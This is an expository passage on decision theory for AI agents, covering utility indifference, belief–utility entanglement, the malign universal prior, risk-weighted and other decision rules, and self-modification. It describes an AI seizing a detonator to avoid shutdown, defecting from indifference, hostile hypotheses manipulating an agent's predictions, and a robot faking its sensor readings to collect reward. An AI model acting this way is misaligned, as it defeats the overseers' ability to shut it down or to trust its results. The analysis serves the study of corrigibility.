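Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had already put this freedom to use. He imagines people who guard against a powerful AI by keeping a finger on a detonator. An AI that would lose by being blown up has a reason to seize the detonator before it misbehaves. Armstrong proposes tying the explosion to a random event, such as a quantum measurement, and making the AI indifferent to the result. Take all the possible worlds that share one history up to the measurement. Let *U*<sub>1</sub> be the AI's expected utility if the result is 1, which almost certainly sets off the explosives, and *U*<sub>0</sub> its expected utility if the result is 0. The new utility function *v* equals the old function *u*, except that in worlds where the result is 1,

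$$v = u - U_1 + U_0$$

If the AI expects a utility of 50 without the explosion and 2 with it, the correction adds 48 to every world with the explosion. The AI now expects 50 either way and gains nothing by disarming the explosives. Armstrong proves that, before the measurement, the AI will make the same decisions whatever the probability of each result. It acts like an AI that is certain the result will be 0, although its beliefs about the explosives are accurate. *Utility vs Probability* therefore treats indifference as a special case of the exchange, in which the odds go to zero or infinity.

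*U*<sub>1</sub> and *U*<sub>0</sub> are expected utilities, so the correction has to use the AI's own probabilities, and a designer cannot make it by adjusting the utilities from outside. It also has to be right for each history separately. Suppose an AI is indifferent to a coin toss, and then someone it dislikes bets on heads. Unless the correction covers histories that include the bet, the AI will prefer tails. Armstrong expects a self-improving AI to keep its indifference unless something outside penalises it, such as another agent that swears to blow up AIs with such utility functions. He warns that this is not automatic. An AI might also defeat the purpose by raising the value of defection in worlds where the measurement never happens.

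### What choices reveal about beliefs

Economists met the same exchange when they tried to infer people's beliefs from their choices. In Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, someone who would rather receive 100 dollars if a bridge is sound than 100 dollars if it is broken must think the bridge is more likely to be sound than broken. But this inference assumes that the money is equally valuable in both cases. If the bridge were broken, a traveller might need the money more, to pay for a long detour. Utilities that vary in this way are called state-dependent. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, among others, examined this problem in 1990.

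*A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that Savage's axioms do not imply his assumption that an outcome has the same utility in every state, and that infinitely many probability functions fit the same preferences. Another can be constructed by multiplying each state's probability by any positive factor, rescaling the results to add up to 1, and dividing the utilities in each state by that state's factor. So even if a person has definite beliefs and chooses exactly as the theory requires, their choices cannot show whether Savage's probabilities are those beliefs.

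The original robot, for example, has a twin that puts the chance of a broken bridge at 0.02 but multiplies every utility in that state by 49/9. Driving onto a broken bridge is then worth -490. The fast route has an expected utility of 0.98 × 10 - 0.02 × 490 = 0 and the road has one of about 4.36, so the twin also takes the road. It would also make the same choice as the original on every bet about the bridge. An observer who saw only these choices could not tell whether the robot considered a broken bridge fairly likely or extremely bad.

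Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, give axioms for preferences of this kind, but the probabilities are not unique. They also offer an economic reason for treating one set as the agent's subjective probabilities. Another remedy is to ask the agent what it would choose if the probabilities were some given numbers. Its answers provide evidence beyond its ordinary choices.

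*Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* describes a similar problem with two billionaires who switch their donations to AI alignment research. April gives the research a 10 per cent chance of success and values success at 10 billion lives. Autumn gives it a 0.001 per cent chance and values success at 100 trillion lives. Both calculate an expected value of one billion lives, and both donate. April changed her mind about a fact and Autumn about a moral question, but an observer could not tell this from their donations. Professional traders use the same freedom when they price financial products. They treat losses as more likely than they are so that they can treat all money as equally valuable, which simplifies the mathematics.

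### Mixing probabilities with utilities

Savage's theory gives probabilities only to states of the world. Richard Jeffrey's book *The Logic of Decision* (1965), which drew on mathematical work by Ethan Bolker, gives a probability and a value to every event, including the event that the agent takes a particular action. This allows a more thorough mixing. Vladimir Nesov described it in *Bayesian Utility* (2009). Let *P* be the probability of an event, *V* its expected utility, and *Q* = *P* × *V*. For two events that cannot both happen, the *P* and *Q* of "one or the other" are simply the sums. The agent ranks events by the ratio *Q*/*P*, so one can replace both numbers with mixtures:

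$$P' = aP + bQ, \qquad Q' = cP + dQ$$

The ranking stays the same as long as *ad* - *bc* and every *P′* are positive. Abram Demski's *Probability is Real and Value is Complex* presents Scott Garrabrant's geometric version. Each event is an arrow with coordinates *P* and *Q*, and the mixing stretches, slants or rotates all the arrows without changing the order of their slopes.

The result can be strange. For example, suppose the bridge robot has not yet decided and gives each route a probability of 0.5. Set *P′* = *P* + 0.01*Q* and leave *Q* unchanged.

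| Event | *P* | *V* | *P′* | *V′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, sound | 0.45 | 10 | 0.495 | 9.09 |
| Fast, broken | 0.05 | -90 | 0.005 | -900 |
| Careful, sound | 0.45 | 4 | 0.468 | 3.85 |
| Careful, broken | 0.05 | 4 | 0.052 | 3.85 |
| Fast | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Careful | 0.5 | 4 | 0.52 | 3.85 |

The new probabilities add up to 1.02, but dividing them all by 1.02 would bring the total to 1 without changing the ranking. The transformed robot assigns a 10 per cent chance to the bridge being broken if the robot takes the road, but only 1 per cent if it drives fast, as if its own choice were evidence about the bridge. It also assigns a utility of -900 to driving onto a broken bridge. These changes offset each other, so it takes the road, as the original robot does. Demski finds the same false correlation in an example with two paths and two possible worlds. He accepts the correlation, which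 Savage's axioms rule out, as a counterintuitive consequence of Jeffrey and Bolker's axioms.

The mixing factor, 0.01 in the table, cannot exceed 1/90, because a larger factor would give driving onto a broken bridge a negative probability. If outcomes could be arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad, no factor would be small enough to avoid negative probabilities. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* notes that such unbounded utilities restore a unique probability function, and that treating judgements of the form "this is more likely than that" as basic data also restores it.

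Nesov also shows that fixing the probabilities restricts which preferences an agent can have. Suppose three prizes are worth 10, 8 and 0. If they are equally likely, "the first or the third" is worth 5 and "the second or the third" is worth 4. As long as the chances are equal, any utilities that put the first prize above the second give the same order. But if the chances are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the order reverses, because the first pair is worth 2 and the second about 4.4. Nesov concludes that the prior, meaning the probabilities an agent starts with, is half of its preference.

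### How far the division is a choice of representation

In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, Wei Dai takes up Nesov's result and asks why people divide their preferences into beliefs and values as they do. This matters in practice because people treat beliefs as correctable and values as deserving respect. Dai's example is Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that works out what an ideal humanity would want, partly by replacing people's wrong beliefs with right ones. If the line between beliefs and values were arbitrary, the AI's decision about what to correct would be arbitrary too. Nesov replied that the choice of representation is not very interesting, since it makes no difference to behaviour. Dai pointed back to Yudkowsky's proposal, in which the AI treats beliefs and values differently.

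Dai also offers two tentative reasons for the usual division. An agent with a probability function and a utility function has to update only one of them when it receives evidence, whereas an agent with two probability functions would have to update both. And people who start from the same prior can share their conclusions without sharing all the evidence. Both reasons are about convenience, but the division also affects how a machine works, because it determines which of the machine's stored numbers change when it learns something.

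Dai and Nesov are right that a given set of choices does not fix the division between probabilities and utilities, but a program's code may still do so. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues that descriptions of an agent can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. The original robot and its twin make the same bets, but an engineer could open both, read 0.1 in one and 0.02 in the other, and see which number changes when an inspection report arrives.

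### Whether editing beliefs differs from editing utilities

Armstrong recommended editing utilities because he thought false beliefs were dangerous. This was partly because they might not be stable. Suppose the robot gets its estimate of 0.1 by multiplying a 0.2 chance of a flood by a 0.5 chance that a flood breaks the bridge. If someone changes the result to 0.02 but leaves the other two numbers alone, the robot's beliefs contradict one another, and it will get 0.1 again the next time it multiplies them.

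In the comments under *Utility vs Probability*, a reader challenged Armstrong to name a situation where the two edits would lead to different outcomes. The reader argued that if there was none, one edit could hardly be safe and the other dangerous. Armstrong suggested the extreme case where the factor shrinks to zero. An AI that believes it is in an impossible world seemed to him more dangerous than one that believes it is in a world it cannot improve or worsen. He then admitted his real reason, which was that the utility edit felt safer because all the proposals he had heard for giving an AI false beliefs seemed to fail. The reader was unpersuaded and said that the utility edit might only obscure the problem.

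Armstrong later gave a better reason. Anyone who changes one probability has to change all the related ones to match, whereas a change to utilities is consistent from the start. The reply was that there is a standard way to make the matching changes. Doubling the probability of every complete world in which *X* is true, then rescaling, doubles the odds of *X*. The agent's beliefs change just as they would if it had seen evidence for *X*, so they stay consistent.

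The reader was right about agents that cannot affect *X* and that update consistently. The extreme case differs only once *X* has happened. An agent that gave *X* a probability of zero would have to divide by zero to update its beliefs. An agent that assigns equal utility to all worlds where *X* happens can still understand what has happened, but has no reason to prefer one action to another.

A consistent edit can still worsen decisions it was not meant to affect. Multiplying the probability of every world with a broken bridge by 9/49 also lowers the robot's chance of a flood, from 0.2 to about 0.13. Suppose the robot can pack a tarpaulin, which lowers utility by 1 but saves cargo worth 6 in a flood. At 0.2 the tarpaulin saves an expected 1.2 and the robot packs it, but at 0.13 it saves less than 0.8 and the robot leaves it behind. *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* raises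 this objection against using wrong probabilities in real life. Armstrong's utility edit has the same side effect, because it shrinks the value of everything in a world with a broken bridge, including dry cargo. A narrower edit that only raises the value of driving onto a broken bridge, from -90 to -40, would make the fast route worth 5, and the robot would still pack the tarpaulin.

The same post objects that wrong probabilities change by the wrong amount when evidence arrives. A founder might find it comforting to swap a 10 per cent chance of 9 billion dollars for a 90 per cent chance of 1 billion, which has the same expected profit. Suppose the founder then receives news that is twice as likely if the company is going to succeed. The true chance rises from 10 to about 18 per cent, nearly doubling the expected profit, but the substituted chance rises only from 90 to about 95 per cent. It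 would have to reach 164 per cent to produce the same increase. This objection works against any swap that merely preserves one expected value, but not against Armstrong's exchange, because evidence multiplies odds, just as his edit does. If both edited robots receive a report of cracks that is five times as likely for a broken bridge, both return to the road.

Evidence can still undo a belief edit when the belief is about a general rate. Suppose someone lowers the robot's estimate of the share of bridges that are broken from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. The robot then sees inspection results for 1,000 bridges, of which 100 are broken. Unless the edit also made the robot nearly certain of the lower figure, its estimate returns to about 10 per cent and it goes back to the road. A robot that instead multiplies its utilities by 9/49 in cases where the bridge is broken keeps driving fast after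 seeing the same results.

### Capture through the prior

Hypotheses built to influence an agent can also redirect its beliefs without any edit, if its prior gives them weight. The best-known version of this argument concerns the Solomonoff prior, an idealised starting point for prediction. It covers every computer program that could produce the agent's observations and gives a program of length *L* bits a weight proportional to 2<sup>-*L*</sup>, however long the program takes to run, so each additional bit halves the weight. The agent drops the programs that contradict what it has seen and predicts with the rest.

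*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* traces the claim that this prior is "malign" to a 2016 blog post by Paul Christiano. Mark Xu laid out the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). Some short programs simulate whole universes. One such universe could be Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Xu guesses that the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and a procedure for reading out some of the cells might together take about 16 bytes. Intelligent beings in that universe could work out that agents elsewhere rely on the prior, and could guess which of their own cells a short program would read. By controlling those cells, they would control the program's predictions. They could simulate such an agent's world and predict it correctly until the program had gained enough weight, then give false predictions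 when the agent faced an important decision.

This hypothesis competes with ones that involve no manipulation, but those are also long. A program of that kind must pick out the agent's observations from everything else in its universe, and Xu guesses that this takes at least a million bytes of information. Specifying another universe takes only a few more bytes, which adds little by comparison. The beings can also ignore the many agents that don't interest them and concentrate on important decisions by agents whose version of the prior favours them.

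Suppose the bridge robot assigns such a hypothesis a probability of 5 per cent. The hypothesis matches the others on the fast route but predicts that taking the road today will lead to a loss of 90. The road's expected utility is then 0.95 × 4 - 0.05 × 90 = -0.7, and the fast route's is still 0, so the robot drives onto the bridge. It has applied its utility function correctly, and nobody has changed its code or its prior.

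Xu argues that a program can predict correctly and then lie without anyone writing the lie into it, because the lie follows from the aims of the beings that the program simulates. This is his answer to the objection that such a program must be longer than one that only predicts correctly, and so should have less weight. He also doesn't think that beings with opposing aims must cancel each other out. One simple universe might have most of the influence, or a hundred equally influential ones might each act with a chance of 1 per cent. He leaves open whether the beings would find the enormous computation worthwhile.

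The blogger nostalgebraist, in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, questions whether the beings could do their part. No computable universe contains a computer that can calculate the Solomonoff prior. The argument therefore works only if the beings can understand the prior well enough to control it without being able to use it. A commenter replied that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem differ greatly in efficiency.

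Cole Wyeth had rejected the argument on the ground that a good prior should give the possibility of a simulation the weight it deserves, in which case there is no attack. He partly retracts this in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). The Solomonoff prior does not include the fact that its user is a computer inside the world it predicts, so it does not favour a computer over the inside of a star as the source of the observations. A hypothesis about beings who seek out decision-makers needs little extra information to explain why the observations come from a decision-maker, and so gains weight it may not deserve.

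Wyeth still doubts that the attack would succeed. The other universe would have to be simple, evolve intelligent life early, have a lot of computing power and contain beings who care about influencing worlds they can never visit. Those beings might also have to coordinate with rivals. Their hypothesis loses weight each time an important moment passes without interference. He guesses that the prior is probably not malign "in practice", and he notes that a real machine could run only an approximation of it, to which the argument may or may not apply.

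One reader of Wyeth's post proposed such an approximation, which considers only programs below a fixed length and running time. Its total prediction error, measured in bits, cannot exceed the length of the best efficient predictor. Another reader answered that manipulative hypotheses also predict well on average and can still be wrong at critical moments. A single well-timed error could be enough, and the limit allows many. A prediction that gives the true outcome a chance of 1 in 1,024 adds 10 bits of error, so a limit of 1,000 bits permits 100 errors of that size.

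David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that the problem does not depend on the Solomonoff prior and follows from a more general argument. If so, giving the agent a different prior might not protect it. Another proposal is to change how the agent decides, so that it refuses on principle to give in to anyone who might be simulating it and nobody would gain by trying to manipulate it. The objection, also in the discussion of Wyeth's post, is that the agent would first have to recognise that it was in such a situation, and could do so only with beliefs the manipulators had already influenced.

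## How the decision rule can change actions while utilities and beliefs stay fixed

Changing the rule that combines a robot's utilities and beliefs can change its route, even if the utilities and beliefs stay the same. Suppose the robot knows that the bridge has a 0.02 chance of being broken. If it maximises expected utility, it drives over the bridge, which has an expected utility of 8, compared with 4 for the road. Other rules would make the same robot take the road, and philosophers have defended some of them as rational.

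### Probability weighting

People rarely weigh outcomes by their bare probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, asked 25 graduate students to choose between gambles and sure sums of money. The median student valued a 5 per cent chance of $100 at $14, and a 95 per cent chance at only $78. To describe choices like these, the two psychologists fitted a curve that turns a probability *p* into a decision weight:

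$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\delta}}{\left(p^{\delta} + (1-p)^{\delta}\right)^{1/\delta}}$$

The median exponent *δ* was 0.69 for losses and 0.61 for gains. With either value, the curve inflates small probabilities and shrinks moderate and large ones.

An agent that transformed each probability separately could pick a gamble even though another offered at least as good a chance of reaching every level of utility. Rank-dependent rules avoid this by weighting the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome. If the possible utilities run from the worst, *u*<sub>1</sub>, to the best, *u*<sub>n</sub>, the value of an option is

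$$V = u_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r\big(P(\text{at least } u_i)\big)\,(u_i - u_{i-1})$$

The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by a weight *r*(*x*), where *x* is the probability of doing at least that well. If *r*(*x*) = *x*, this gives ordinary expected utility.

For the fast route, the formula gives -90 + 100 × *r*(0.98), which is 8 if the weight equals the probability. With Tversky and Kahneman's curve for losses, the weight on a broken bridge is about 0.062 instead of 0.02, which leaves about 0.938 for a sound one. The fast route is then worth about 3.8, so the robot takes the road.

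The margin is thin, because the robot switches once the weight on a broken bridge passes 0.06. The calculation also simplifies the original theory, which weights gains and losses separately around a neutral point. If that point is a utility of 0, the fast route is worth about 3.1 and the robot still takes the road. A more serious problem is that Tversky and Kahneman consider their curve reliable only for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. They warn that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them. A robot that neglected the 0.02 would value the fast route at 10.

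### Risk-weighted expected utility

Tversky and Kahneman wanted to describe how people choose, whereas the philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), defends a rank-dependent rule as a rational way to choose. Her rule, risk-weighted expected utility, uses the formula above, and she calls *r* the agent's risk function. Easwaran explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (2026) that the weight of an outcome depends on its own probability and on the probability of getting something strictly better.

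Buchak's usual example is *r*(*x*) = *x*². If *x* is the chance that a gamble turns out at least as well as some given outcome, *x*² is the chance that two independent tries both do. An agent with this function therefore values a gamble at the average utility of the worse of two tries. With a 0.02 chance of a broken bridge, the fast route is worth 6.04 to this robot, so it drives over the bridge. If the chance were 0.04, an expected-utility robot would still take the fast route, which it would value at 6, compared with 4 for the road. The risk-weighted robot would value the fast route at only 2.16 and take the road.

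The French economist Maurice Allais described the best-known choices that motivate such rules. Most people prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Most also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble that pays $1 million with probability 0.89, $5 million with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. Someone who maximises expected utility cannot have both preferences, whatever their utilities. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first preference means that 0.1 × *u*($5m) exceeds 0.11 × *u*($1m), and the second means the opposite.

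A risk-weighted agent can have both preferences, for example if $1 million has a utility of 1, $5 million has a utility of 2, and *r*(*x*) = *x*².

| Gamble | Expected utility | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of $5m | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 11% chance of $1m | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| 89% chance of $1m, 10% chance of $5m, 1% chance of nothing | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| $1m for certain | 1 | 1 |

Both agents take the 10 per cent chance of $5 million, but only the risk-weighted agent takes the certain million.

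### Ignoring very small probabilities

Some philosophers think agents should ignore very unlikely possibilities. One of their examples is Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger asks for a little money and promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) explains that an agent whose utilities have no upper limit will pay if the promise is big enough, however unlikely the stranger is to be telling the truth. *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* proposes that agents instead treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the utilities involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) traces this idea back to Nicolaus Bernoulli in the eighteenth century.

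Ignoring small probabilities can make the robot take more risks. Suppose the bridge has a 0.001 probability of collapsing, and a collapse would kill someone, which the utility function scores at -9,000. The fast route over the bridge then has an expected utility of about 1, so an expected-utility robot takes the road. A robot that ignores any probability below 0.01 values the fast route at 10 and takes it. The result also depends on how finely the robot divides the possibilities. If it lists a hundred separate ways for the bridge to fail, each with a probability of 0.001, it may ignore a total risk of 10 per cent.

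### Newcomb's problem

The rules so far differ in how much weight they give a probability, whereas causal and evidential decision theory differ in which probability an agent should use when its choice is evidence for something that the choice cannot affect. The standard example is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time puts two boxes in front of an agent. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing if the predictor expected it to take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes and left. Suppose each dollar is worth one unit of utility.

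An evidential agent values each choice by what it expects to find given that it makes that choice. If it takes only the opaque box, the million is there with probability 0.99, so that choice is worth 990,000. If it takes both, the million is there with probability 0.01, so that choice is worth only 10,000 + 1,000 = 11,000, and the agent therefore takes just the opaque box.

A causal agent judges each choice by what it would cause. Its choice can't change what is already in the boxes, so it gives the million the same probability, *q*, whichever choice it considers. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000*q*, and taking both is worth 1,000,000*q* + 1,000. Taking both is better by 1,000 whatever *q* is, so it takes both and will probably leave with $1,000.

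The two agents would give the same answers to any question about the boxes. They agree on how accurate the predictor is, how often people who take one box find the million, and that taking a box does not change what is in it. But an engineer has some choice about where in the code to put the difference between the agents. In a program built like Everitt and colleagues' model, the engineer could switch from evidential to causal choice by changing what the belief function returns, without changing the line that picks the highest number.

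A causal agent that can rewrite itself may not stay causal. Suppose the predictor will scan its program tomorrow. Rewriting itself today would change the prediction, so the agent expects to get 990,000 if it becomes an agent that takes one box, and 11,000 if it stays as it is. If the predictor scanned it yesterday, a rewrite cannot affect the prediction, so the agent has no reason to make one. The causal agent would therefore rewrite itself to take one box from predictors that scan it after the rewrite, and both boxes from predictors that scanned it before.

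The evidential agent has no reason to change its rule in this case, but it does if both boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor fills the large box only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. Once the agent sees the million, its choice is no longer evidence about what the box contains, so it takes both. The predictor foresees this 99 per cent of the time and leaves the large box empty, so the agent averages $11,000. An agent that reliably left the $1,000 would average about $990,000. An evidential agent therefore has a reason, before it sees the boxes, to commit itself to leaving the $1,000.

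### Choosing a plan in advance or each act as it comes

An agent can choose each act when it arises, given everything it knows by then, or it can choose the best complete plan, called a policy, in advance and carry it out. The best policy can include acts that look bad when their time comes. In the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an agent that sees the million dollars has a utility function that assigns 1,001,000 to taking both boxes and 1,000,000 to taking one. The best policy is still to take one, because the predictor puts the million there only if it expects the agent to leave the other box. Some researchers have proposed "updateless" agents, which always act on the policy they would have chosen before they learned anything.

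An agent that binds itself to a fixed policy uses its utility function to choose that policy, and with different utilities it would have chosen a different one. Once it has installed the policy, the utility function no longer affects what it does in front of the boxes, and the agent had good reasons, by its own standards, for disconnecting it.

The same gap between plans and acts appears without any predictor. *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (Thoma 2019) starts from a story told by the economist Paul Samuelson, who offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets together. The hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and a less than 0.5 per cent chance of an overall loss.

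Suppose the colleague values every dollar equally and has Buchak's function *r*(*x*) = *x*². One bet is worth -100 + 0.25 × 300 = -25 dollars, so he refuses it. Two bets together are worth -$12.50, three about $9.40, and a hundred more than $4,000, because wins and losses tend to average out over more bets.

The colleague is now offered one bet a day for a hundred days. Decision theorists call an agent sophisticated if it treats each choice as the start of a new problem and predicts how it will choose later. A sophisticated colleague knows he will refuse the bet on the last day, because it will be a single bet. That makes the bet on the day before a single bet too, so he refuses it as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so he takes no bets and wins nothing, even though he would pay up to $4,000 beforehand to make sure he took them all. A resolute agent picks the plan it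 prefers at the outset and sticks to it, so a resolute colleague takes every bet without paying to bind himself.

Thoma adds that the backward reasoning works only if there is a known last day. If the colleague always thinks it likely enough that he will face many more bets, he can accept today's bet even when he follows the sophisticated strategy.

### Whether the other rules are rational

Buchak defends risk-weighting as part of choosing means to one's ends. In her view, utilities measure how good each outcome is and probabilities measure how likely it is. Neither determines how much an agent should care about the worse possibilities compared with the better ones, and reasonable agents can differ on this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup to an even chance of two cups or none. One cannot tolerate a second cup. The other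 would enjoy the second as much as the first, but wants to be sure of having some coffee. Under expected utility theory, both preferences imply that the second cup is worth less than the first, which is false of the drinker who would enjoy both equally.

The orthodox explanation also has strange consequences for money. If someone turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at every level of wealth, and maximises expected utility, then the value they place on an extra dollar must fall very fast as they get richer. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that this person must also reject an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large.

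Critics reply that agents with such rules make plans and then want to break them. Suppose the risk-weighted agent from the table holds the gamble, and a draw from 100 tickets will decide the outcome. The agent pays a small fee to exchange the gamble for the certain million, since 1 is more than 0.9901. Eighty-nine of the tickets would have paid $1 million either way. If the agent then learns that its ticket is one of the other eleven, it can keep the certain million or return to the gamble, which now offers a 10/11 chance of $5 million. The gamble is now worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so the agent pays a second fee to return to it and has lost both fees to hold what it held at the start. *On expected utility, part 2* describes the same pattern with lives that depend on coin tosses. The agent pays a dollar to switch before the toss and another to switch back if the coin lands heads, so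 it wastes two dollars half the time.

Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump. Gustafsson (2022) argues that we can defend every axiom of expected utility theory with money pumps. In his simplest case, an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It starts with A, trades it for C, trades C for B, and then pays to get A back. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a proof by Peter Hammond (1988) shows that agents who do not maximise expected utility will either be inconsistent over time or care about something other than consequences.

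Ignoring small probabilities leads to the same trouble, and Kosonen calls one kind of money pump a difficult challenge for anyone who wants to ignore them. In the bridge example, suppose that only a flood can break the bridge, that floods come one day in twenty, and that a flood breaks the bridge one time in ten. In advance, the chance of a collapse is 0.005, so a robot that ignores probabilities below 0.01 values "always drive fast" at 10. It values "drive fast unless there is a flood" at 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 4 = 9.7, so it would pay to commit itself to always driving fast. When a flood comes, the chance of a broken bridge is 0.1, which is too large to ignore. The fast route is now worth 0 and the road 4, so the robot would pay to undo the commitment. An expected-utility robot values the plans at 9.5 and 9.7, so it prefers to avoid the bridge in a flood, and still prefers this when the flood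 arrives.

Defenders of other rules can answer that a resolute agent avoids all these losses by keeping to its plan. The usual objection is that the agent must then act against its preferences when the time comes. Thoma thinks resolute choice can be rational, provided that only the utility function expresses the agent's goals. But she argues that it takes away much of the point of Buchak's theory. Every small bet is one of many that an agent faces over its lifetime, and a resolute agent that takes them all into account will choose almost like an expected-utility maximiser. If agents may instead consider each bet alone, their choices depend on how they frame the problem, and the risk function no longer describes a steady attitude to risk.

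Another reply is that the rival theories were never needed. *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* (2016) argues that orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. A common way to do this is to describe outcomes in more detail, so that ending up with nothing after passing up a guaranteed million is worse than just ending up with nothing. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Risk and Rationality* notes that Buchak rejects this strategy. Another drawback is that a theory that lets anyone redescribe outcomes freely may rule out nothing. For someone building a machine, redescription also moves the attitude to risk from the decision rule into the utility function, where it becomes one more thing to specify correctly.

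### Whether a self-modifying agent would keep its rule

A common view is that almost any agent able to rewrite itself will become an expected-utility maximiser. The argument is that an agent that foresees the losses above, in which it pays to switch and then pays to switch back, has a reason to remove that pattern from its program. It can do so by choosing a whole policy at once. The more separate gambles the policy covers, the closer the agent's best choices come to those of a maximiser.

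This argument applies to the bridge robot with Tversky and Kahneman's weights. It values a single fast trip at 3.8 and takes the road. But if it plans a hundred deliveries past a hundred different bridges, the formula gives about 800 for a hundred fast trips and 400 for a hundred trips by road, so the robot would rewrite itself to drive fast. The robot that ignores small probabilities has a similar reason to change if it plans over a long enough period. Over a thousand days like those described above, the chance of at least one collapse is more than 99 per cent, which is far too large for it to ignore.

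But the present rule can still matter, because these agents use it to judge the rewrite. Risks average out only if the gambles are many, independent and similar in size. A risk-weighted agent that expects many small gambles and one with most of its future at stake would install something close to expected-utility maximisation for the small gambles and keep its caution for the large one. A robot with a short planning horizon may even make its rule harder to escape. If the robot in the flood example plans only one day ahead, it binds itself to drive onto the bridge in a flood.

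Satisficers, which accept any option whose expected utility reaches a set level, fit the view more loosely. A bridge robot with a level of 3 would accept either route, since the road is worth 4 and the other route 8. Armstrong explains in *Agents that don't become maximisers* why such an agent can turn into a maximiser. Whenever some option is good enough, the best option is too, so a maximiser's choices never violate the satisficer's rule. A satisficer could still take the road, which a maximiser would reject. The satisficer's rule therefore permits it to become a maximiser but doesn't require it to, and a satisficer that stays as it is loses nothing by its own standard.

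### Agents that want a middling expectation

Armstrong also describes agents that generally don't turn into maximisers. They maximise *f*(*E*(*U*)), where *E*(*U*) is the expected utility and *f* is a function that rises in some places and falls in others. This differs from maximising *E*(*f*(*U*)), which is ordinary expected-utility maximisation with *f*(*U*) as the utility function. Suppose *f* is 1 between 4 and 6 and 0 elsewhere. An even chance of utility 0 or 10 has an expected utility of 5, so Armstrong's agent gives it the highest possible score, 1, but an agent that maximises *E*(*f*(*U*)) gives it 0 because neither result lies between 4 and 6.

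In Armstrong's example, three actions give utilities of 0, 5 and 10. Chance removes one of them, and the agent picks one of the other two. It has to decide in advance which action to pick from each possible pair, so there are eight deterministic policies.

| Choice from 0 and 5 | Choice from 5 and 10 | Choice from 0 and 10 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.67 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.33 |
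| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 6.67 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 8.33 |

Only two of these policies have an expectation between 4 and 6, and both are intransitive. One chooses 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0, and the other reverses all three choices. No ranking of the actions produces either policy, so no utility function over the actions does. Picking at random from each pair also gives an expectation of 5, but a maximiser with a strict preference can't do this, because maximisers pick at random only between options they consider equally good. A maximiser that considered every pair equal would accept all eight policies, but Armstrong's agent accepts only two of them.

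The argument for becoming a maximiser fails here because an agent can choose between policies without maximising. Armstrong's agent already chooses its whole policy at once, and it rejects the policy that maximises *U* because that policy scores 8.33, which is above its range. Money pump arguments are also weaker here. They show that an agent loses utility, but a loss matters to this agent only if it moves expected utility out of the range.

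The agent may still rewrite itself, though into something other than a maximiser. With utilities of 0, 5 and 10 it has no need to, because it can wait to see which action disappears, then take 5 if it is available and otherwise toss a coin between 0 and 10. With utilities of 0, 4 and 11, waiting can fail. If only 0 and 4 remain, no mixture gets the agent above 4, so it has no reason to prefer one to the other. If it takes 0 in that case and aims for 5 with the other pairs, its overall expectation is only 3.33. It therefore does better to install one of the intransitive policies beforehand, which raises the expectation to exactly 5. A reply in the discussion under Armstrong's post calls the design "highly unstable" for this kind of reason.

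Information can also harm such an agent. If it can rewrite itself before it learns something, it can always arrange to ignore what it learns. Otherwise, it may do better not to find out, or to forget. Suppose a sealed report will put the result at either 0 or 10, with equal probability, so the agent's expectation is 5. Reading the report would move the expectation out of the range, so the agent has a reason to leave it sealed.

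Someone might limit an agent's expected utility to keep it from following a maximiser's most extreme plans, which could have dangerous side effects. A satisficer is allowed to avoid those plans but is also allowed to follow them. Armstrong points out that limiting expected utility does not rule them out either. If seizing a city's entire road network had a utility of 10 for the robot and doing nothing had a utility of 0, it could toss a coin to choose between the two and have an expected utility of 5.

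## How an agent can satisfy its utility function by corrupting what the function reads

A utility function can score only the information that reaches it. Suppose the bridge robot's function reads a location sensor and a clock, and returns 10 for a quick arrival, 4 for a slow one and -90 for a fall into the river. If the robot learns to make the sensor show the far bank while it sits in the depot, it can score 10 without going near the bridge. The load never leaves the depot, even though the robot's utility function is unchanged, its beliefs are accurate and it picks the option with the highest expected utility.

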